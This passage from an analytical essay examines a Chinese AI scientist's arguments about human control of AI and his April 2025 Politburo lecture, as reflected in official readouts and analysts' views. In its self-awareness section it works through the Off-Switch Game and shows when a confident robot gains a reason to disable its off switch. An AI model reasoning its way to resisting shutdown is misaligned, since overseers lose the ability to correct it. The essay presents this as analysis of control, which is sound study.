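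The argument is harder to apply to modern AI, because a neural network learns from examples and has no written list of conditions. It can respond sensibly to a situation that no programmer described, but it can also fail when no one can identify a missing rule, as the driving models did when they overlooked fires and falling cyclists. Learning replaces a list that people knew was incomplete, but the gaps in what a network has learned are hard to find in advance.

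### Common sense and self-directed learning, nine years on

The survey's remaining argument was that machine learning at the time lacked common sense and could not direct its own learning. This empirical claim was fair when Zheng and his co-authors made it in February 2017, but unlike their argument about values, it could become false as machine learning improves.

ChinaTalk's contributor thinks large language models have arguably met Zheng's challenge of learning without teachers, because they learn from huge amounts of text without anyone labelling the answers. A sceptic could reply that people wrote the text, and that developers usually train the model further on examples or ratings of good answers. On that view, the models still have millions of teachers, most of whom didn't know they were teaching. Still, when Zheng drew up his list, a program would normally have needed a person to label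 every example, and leading models have moved far beyond that.

Mathematics gives a harder test of whether machines can manage their own work. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy

xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ

when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles completed a proof in the 1990s, with help from Richard Taylor, but it relied on so much other mathematics that translating all of it into a form a computer could check was a huge job. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents did this in 11 days under one researcher. A proof checker tests every step, so an agent cannot get by with an argument that only sounds right.

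Such a project requires a good deal of self-direction, because the agents had to turn a long proof into pieces that a computer would accept and make the pieces fit together. This is strong evidence against the idea that machines can do only short tasks that people have prepared for them. It is weaker evidence of self-directed learning in Zheng's sense. The researcher's goal was fixed from the start, and agents can build on one another's finished pieces without the underlying model learning anything it would carry over to another field.

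The evidence from ordinary software work is more mixed. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company also reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress. This seems to support the survey, since people still took part in most of the work.

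But the 88% counts changes in which a person took part, and doesn't measure how much work that person did. Suppose a change once took a programmer two hours, and she now spends six minutes telling an AI what to do and checking the result. She has still taken part, but her labour has fallen by 95%. The figure also doesn't show why she was involved. She may have supplied common sense that the machine lacked, decided what the software was for, or followed a company rule that someone must approve each change. Only the first would support the survey's argument about learning.

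In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) offer a better way to sort the evidence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Proving Fermat's Last Theorem is an extreme case of a verifiable task. Deciding whether a company should make a certain product is much more open-ended.

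Some arithmetic shows why checking makes such a difference. If a system succeeds on a task with probability p and makes k independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 99.4% chance of producing at least one that works, and a proof checker can identify it. Without a way to tell good attempts from bad ones, the system's chance of choosing a correct one stays at 5%. Real attempts aren't fully independent, so the gain is usually smaller. Developers can also use automatic checks in training, by rewarding a model each time its answer passes, so the advantage grows over time.

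A narrower version of the survey's argument still holds. Zheng and his co-authors were wrong if they thought machines would long be unable to do extended intellectual work on their own. They were closer to the truth in stressing that many human problems are open-ended, because people's remaining lead over machines seems to be largest on such problems. That lead may not last, since Kapoor and colleagues themselves expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on its capabilities.

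Some open-ended tasks have no answer key because nobody has yet found a good test, though further research may provide one, while others have none because people want different things. For example, a proof checker can't decide whether a town should build a park or a car park. In such cases a person is involved to exercise authority, and the survey's argument about values explains this better than any argument about the limits of machine learning.

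### Self-awareness and staying in charge

Zheng's last challenge, self-awareness with emotion and reflection, is in tension with his wish for human control. He could name it as a challenge for the field without urging people to meet it, but he listed it with learning and understanding, which he clearly did want machines to achieve.

Some forms of self-awareness would make a machine easier to control. The 2025 paper calls for robots that can sense their own bodies, and a robot needs to know where its arm is to avoid hitting someone. One that could reflect on its behaviour might notice that it keeps dropping things and ask for help. Fang, Du and Liu (2025) discuss, in a Chinese commentary, whether robots will progress from automation through autonomy to selfhood. They argue that robots can serve people better only if they have some cognitive ability and a sense of their own limits. They also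 expect ethical and social strain, and laws that lag behind.

A machine that understood its own situation might also realize that people can switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) analyses whether a robot would let them. Suppose the robot is considering an action whose value to people is U. Acting at once is worth E[U] on average. Waiting to give a person the chance to stop it is worth E[max(U, 0)] if the person stops only harmful actions, and this is never lower than E[U].

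Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it does 12 worth of harm. Then

- acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2;
- waiting for a person who knows which it is, and can stop it, is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot does better by leaving the switch alone. But if the robot becomes certain that the action is worth 10, waiting no longer gains anything. If the person wrongly stops one good action in ten, waiting is worth only 9 on average, and a robot that only maximizes this total has a reason to disable the switch.

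Reflection could therefore give a robot more reason to accept correction, if it recognized how often it had misunderstood people, or less, if it concluded that it knew best. The calculation also assumes that the robot's aim is to do what is good for people. If it has some other aim, its knowledge of the switch is a danger. The requirement in Zheng's 2026 review that machines stay responsive to human intervention is the right one, but greater self-awareness would not automatically meet it.

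The 2025 paper anticipates companion robots that recognize people's feelings and adapt to them. A robot could do this without having feelings. If engineers did build a machine that could suffer, switching it off or making it work all night might wrong the machine. People could remain in charge of it, but they would have to justify how they used that power, as they do with animals. ChinaTalk's contributor hopes that researchers such as Zheng will think about AI sentience before it becomes a practical problem.

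Zheng could remove much of the tension by separating self-monitoring from feeling in his last challenge. Robots that keep track of their bodies and mistakes would be easier to supervise and better at their jobs. None of the work he describes for them, from clearing up after a disaster to caring for the elderly, obviously requires a machine that feels.

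## The Politburo lecture of April 2025 and what the record shows

Zheng lectured the Politburo on the afternoon of Friday 25 April 2025. Study sessions normally include about 80 minutes of lecturing, but the only official account of what he said is one sentence of 28 Chinese characters. It records that Zheng, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, explained the topic and made suggestions for work. The sentence appears in Xinhua's readout, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), translated by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

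Xinhua's sentence about Zheng follows a formula, so it doesn't show that he pressed the leadership to do anything in particular. Hart noted in *The CCP's Shifting Priorities* (2021) that lecturers at these sessions typically "explain" the topic and often offer "work recommendations". Xinhua used the same Chinese terms for Zheng.

### Xi's remarks

The rest of the readout mostly summarizes a speech by Xi Jinping. The session's subject was "strengthening the development and supervision" of AI. The Politburo's only earlier session on AI, in October 2018, was about the technology's current state and trends, and the computer scientist Gao Wen lectured at it. According to Trivium China's *Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years* (2025), AI was the only scientific or technical subject the Politburo had studied twice.

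Xi spoke mainly about development, calling for breakthroughs in basic theory, high-end chips and foundational software. He wanted companies to lead innovation, AI to speed up scientific research, and students to learn about AI at every stage of their education. He also offered help to developing countries. He admitted that China still had weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies. That admission is missing from CSET's translation but appears in the Chinese text reproduced in CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*.

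Xi warned that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as unprecedented opportunities. To make AI safe, reliable and controllable, he told officials to speed up work on laws, policies and ethical rules, and to build systems for monitoring the technology, warning of risks early and responding to emergencies.

The Chinese text uses two different words where CSET uses "unprecedented". The opportunities are 前所未有, the usual word for "unprecedented", while the risks are 前所未遇, "not encountered before". The official English version, Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025), keeps the distinction by describing the risks as "not seen before". Xi was therefore saying that the risks are new, which is a little weaker than saying they are greater than any others.

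The monitoring and early warning described in the paragraph help officials notice that a system is going wrong, and the emergency response limits the damage. The paragraph doesn't require a person to approve a machine's decisions, so a robot could act alone as long as somebody was watching for trouble and could intervene. Zheng's 2016 call for complete human control and his 2017 human-in-the-loop design were both stricter.

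The readout mentions neither general AI nor superintelligence, but this is weak evidence of what people discussed. The summary of Xi's speech is about 800 Chinese characters long. Xi would take five or six minutes to read it aloud at the pace Gore (2020) estimates for him in *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions*. Gore calculates that two of Xi's earlier study-session speeches would have taken about half an hour and 45 to 50 minutes. Xinhua may therefore have left out most of what Xi said, along with nearly everything Zheng said. The party sometimes publishes a full speech much later, as it did in August 2020 with one Xi had given in 2015.

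### How the party prepares a lecture

The party controls a Politburo lecture much more closely than a university controls an academic talk. Politburo members or central party offices suggest the topic, and Hart thinks Xi probably makes the final decision. Gore believes the party's Central Policy Research Office vets the lecturers and content, while the General Office, another central body, handles the logistics.

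Past lecturers have described the process in more detail, mostly from the years when Hu Jintao led the party (2002–12). Wu, Jiang and Li (2011) interviewed several of them for the China Daily article *Where 'top student' has a new meaning*. Lecturers usually had three to six months to prepare. A team at the lecturer's institution wrote a draft, and the General Office sent it back with suggestions. Zhang Baijia, a party historian, went through at least three or four drafts. Jia Kang, an economist, said lecturers could not depart from the final notes. Zhou Dadi, an energy specialist, said a lecturer could express an opinion but also had to present competing views and tell the leaders which one was mainstream.

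Lecturers also rehearse. Gore cites Qin Yaqing, a specialist in international relations, who spent four months and several mock seminars preparing a 45-minute lecture in 2004. ChinaTalk's anonymous contributor says there can be up to three dress rehearsals, and suggests that officials may have started organizing the AI session in January 2025, when DeepSeek's language models were attracting worldwide attention. That would have left a few months to prepare for the session in late April.

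The lecture is therefore poor evidence that Zheng gave independent advice. Zhang told China Daily that the final draft largely did not reflect the speaker's personal opinion. But he thought lecturers on science and economics had more freedom than those on politics, so Zheng may have had more say over his text than Zhang had. However, Jia, an economist, described tight limits.

The choice of Zheng is weak evidence for a different reason. Officials already knew a good deal about him. He had advised the state for decades and, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI, had been a delegate to three party congresses. If Xi and Zheng agree about AI, it is most likely because the party chose someone whose views already suited it. ChinaTalk's contributor similarly thinks the party picks lecturers to say what Xi expects rather than to offer new ideas of their own.

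Xi has also given scholars a smaller role in these sessions. Gore reports that all 88 lecturers in Hu's first term were scholars, while Xi invited 35 non-scholars in his own first term. Gore thinks the sessions are now more for signalling policy than for learning. Xi's remarks in April 2025 covered topics including chips, taxes, schools and diplomacy, so his staff had almost certainly written most of them before Zheng began to speak.

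A lecturer might have more influence during the months of drafting, when officials read his proposals and can ask him about them. Policies have sometimes followed a lecture. Zhang Li, an education researcher, spoke to the Politburo in August 2006, and the next May the government announced free places for trainee teachers at six universities. Zhang believed his lecture had made a difference. But the Politburo may have chosen the topic because officials were already considering changes, and Jia described the influence of lectures as subtle.

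### What analysts made of Zheng's selection

The week after the session, Stanford University's DigiChina project published Webster and Loke's *Forum*, a collection of comments by eight specialists. Like everyone outside the party, the specialists had little evidence beyond the readout and what they knew of Zheng.

Helen Toner of CSET points out that Xinhua left out generative AI, large language models and AI agents as well as general AI. She describes Zheng as an "old-school machine learning researcher" who works on computer vision and pattern recognition. She thinks the choice of such a speaker reinforces the impression that the Politburo has no special interest in newer developments, but acknowledges that the leadership may only be playing them down in public.

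Zheng's career gives this reading some support. AI Safety in China notes that he has rarely discussed the development of large models in public. But his research field doesn't reliably indicate what he told the Politburo. The strategy paper he submitted eleven weeks later discusses DeepSeek's models and presents large models as central to the future of robotics. Four days after the session, Xi also visited a Shanghai start-up centre with a strong focus on large models.

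Zheng was not the first computer vision specialist to brief senior officials on AI. In 2018 Tan Tieniu, a professor of computer vision and pattern recognition, lectured to the Standing Committee of the national legislature. His text is available in English as *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*. Image recognition was one of AI's greatest successes at the time, so he was a natural choice. In 2025, officials may have chosen Zheng simply because they prefer senior researchers, who usually made their names before large language models existed.

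ChinaTalk's contributor puts Zheng among scientists who worry about risk, and compares him and Gao to Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, deep learning pioneers who warn that people could lose control of advanced AI. The comparison is too strong for Zheng, whose known warnings are mostly about the harm people do with technology. It also does little to explain why the party chose Gao in 2018, because the contributor's evidence for Gao's concern is a paper on the security risks of general AI that Gao co-wrote in 2021.

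The same contributor has a more ordinary and probably better explanation, which is that Zheng's work on computer vision, robotics and AI teaching closely matches what the state already wanted from the technology. Computer vision supports state surveillance, robots are part of the plan to upgrade industry, and the country needs more AI specialists. On this view, the choice of Zheng indicates the government's priorities but not whether it worries about powerful AI.

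Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI are more cautious. They note that the leadership had never before called AI's risks "unprecedented", and that such documents usually give safety only a sentence or two. But Xi did not name a particular technology or describe a specific danger. Chinese standards bodies and security experts increasingly discuss severe risks from advanced AI, including threats to human existence, so Wagner and Zhou consider it plausible but unconfirmed that the session covered these risks, and the evidence supports no stronger conclusion.

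Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thinks China believes it can win its competition with the United States by getting people and companies to use AI, without racing to build general AI. The readout supports this fairly well, because Xi called for an emphasis on applications in his opening summary. Four months later, the State Council's "AI+" policy set targets for how widely people should use AI.

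Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute thinks that officials tacitly support general AI, provided it is economically useful and has basic safety mechanisms. She relies heavily on Xi's call for a "paradigm shift", which she connects with the way AI companies describe leaps in capability. But Xi was referring to AI changing the paradigm of scientific research, which a collection of narrow systems could do by designing drugs or predicting the weather. Zheng's state-funded 2025 paper, which proposes a path to general AI, is better evidence for her view.

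Loke and Costigan could both be right, since a government can promote today's AI while welcoming a more general kind later. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society suggests Chinese leaders have another reason to care about general AI, as they increasingly believe the United States is racing towards it to gain a decisive advantage. If so, they might have wanted to discuss general AI with Zheng without mentioning it in a public summary.

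### Whose words are in the readout

If Zheng influenced Xi's remarks, some of his vocabulary might appear in the readout. The best evidence would be a phrase in the readout that Zheng used before April 2025 and that does not appear in earlier official texts. His 2025 paper overlaps with the readout in several places, but it came afterwards, so he and his co-authors may have borrowed from Xi.

The readout of the 2018 session, available in English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), is the most useful official text for comparison. Some of the 2025 wording has other official precedents. China Policy's *Politburo studies AI developments* notes that the government's 2025 work report has a similar list of national strengths. Wagner and Zhou identify earlier documents with comparable safety measures.

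| Wording in the April 2025 readout | Earlier official texts | 2025 paper by Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, reliable and controllable AI | Same phrase in the 2018 readout | Wants controllable robots, but does not use the phrase |
| Breakthroughs in theory, methods and tools | Nearly the same list in the 2018 readout | Complains of gaps in theory and algorithms |
| Strengths in data, industry and market size | Similar list in the 2025 work report | Lists all three |
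| Monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Similar measures in 2021 ethics guidelines and a February 2025 emergency plan | No such measures for AI |
| AI as an international public good | No earlier government use, according to AI Safety in China | Absent |
| Better evaluation of talent | National reforms from 2018 | Criticizes current evaluation |

Zheng did not introduce the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable". The minister of state security had also used it in an essay ten days before the session. DigiChina's 2018 translation has "secure" instead of "safe", but the Chinese word, 安全, means both, so the different English wording does not show a change of policy.

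The call for monitoring and emergency response has no clear link to Zheng either. In his 2025 paper, "early warning" refers only to maintaining bridges, pipelines and electricity pylons. If he had suggested an emergency system for AI to the Politburo, we might expect him to mention it in a strategy paper a few months later, though that paper is mainly about robots.

ChinaTalk's contributor links Xi's phrase about a public good to Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who has lectured at three study sessions and was lead author of a report describing AI safety as a "global public good". But Xi was referring to the benefits of AI, not its safety, and he used the word for "international" where the report had "global". The link to Xue is therefore plausible but uncertain, and nothing connects the phrase to Zheng.

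Talent evaluation is the topic Zheng is most likely to have influenced. Xi wanted better ways of judging researchers, whereas the 2018 readout covered only their training. Zheng has complained that pressure to produce results makes researchers feel "like ants on a hot wok" and choose less ambitious projects. But Beijing had been trying since 2018 to reform how researchers are evaluated, and many other scientists had complained about it. Xi could easily have raised the subject even if someone else had given the lecture.

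Xinhua's readout of the April 2025 session, at which Zheng lectured, does not use the terms most closely associated with him. It does not mention hybrid-augmented intelligence, human-in-the-loop systems or embodied intelligence. The 2018 readout was closer to his programme, because Xi listed "human-machine cooperation" and "autonomous operation" among AI's new characteristics, repeating a list in the State Council's 2017 plan. Neither item appears in the 2025 readout.

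No phrase in the readout can confidently be credited to Zheng based on the available wording. He may still have changed how some of the leaders think, since a lecturer can clarify a technical problem for politicians who later discuss it in their own words.

### After the session

Neither Zheng nor his university appears to have published an account of the lecture. A Xi'an Jiaotong University bulletin of 29 April opened with Xi's remarks and repeated the official sentence about Zheng.

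A talk Zheng gave three months later is a better guide to his thinking that spring. Song and Chen (2025), in *WAIC2025：AI加速重构产业生态* ("WAIC 2025: AI accelerates the restructuring of industry"), report that at the World AI Conference in Shanghai he divided AI's development into four stages. In the first, people gave machines knowledge and rules. In the second, people picked out the features machines should learn from. In the third, the present stage of deep learning, machines learn for themselves from raw data and labels. In the fourth, a future "intent-driven" stage, people will give machines tasks and goals, and the machines will perceive and understand the world as people do, achieving general AI.

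Zheng may have told the Politburo something similar, as the two talks were only three months apart. If he did, Xinhua's omission of general AI is misleading. In his four stages, even the most capable machines would get their goals from people, which is how he reconciles general AI with human authority. He developed this idea in his 2026 review.

Lower officials responded mainly to Xi. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* describes provincial leaders scrambling to show that they shared his priorities. Official policy can also draw on remarks from study sessions. For example, Hart notes that official guidance on blockchain in 2021 cited a speech Xi had made at a session two years earlier.

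Something similar may have happened with AI. In October 2025 the national legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article supports research on basic theory and calls for better ethical rules and stronger risk monitoring. The drafters probably had Xi's remarks in mind. If so, this would be evidence that the session mattered, but it wouldn't show that Zheng's advice had any effect.

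The Politburo next discussed the internet in November 2025, in a study session on online content. In an introduction to Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party*, CSET concludes that Xi sees AI more as a help to the party's control of the Chinese internet than as a threat to it. "Controllable" AI could therefore mean AI that the state can control, even if a driver or a patient has no way to overrule it.

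By July 2026 Xi was speaking more directly about autonomy. In his speech to the World AI Conference, he asked how people should live with machines once machines begin to think, and how to ensure safety when algorithms take part in decisions. These questions are closer to Zheng's interests than anything in the April 2025 readout. But AI had advanced a great deal in those 15 months, and Xi had many other advisers.

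Xi also reused the phrase "human-machine collaboration" (人机协同), listing it with cross-disciplinary integration and shared innovation. The 2018 readout lists the same three items in the same order, so he was apparently repeating a party formula that was more than six years old by the time of Zheng's lecture.
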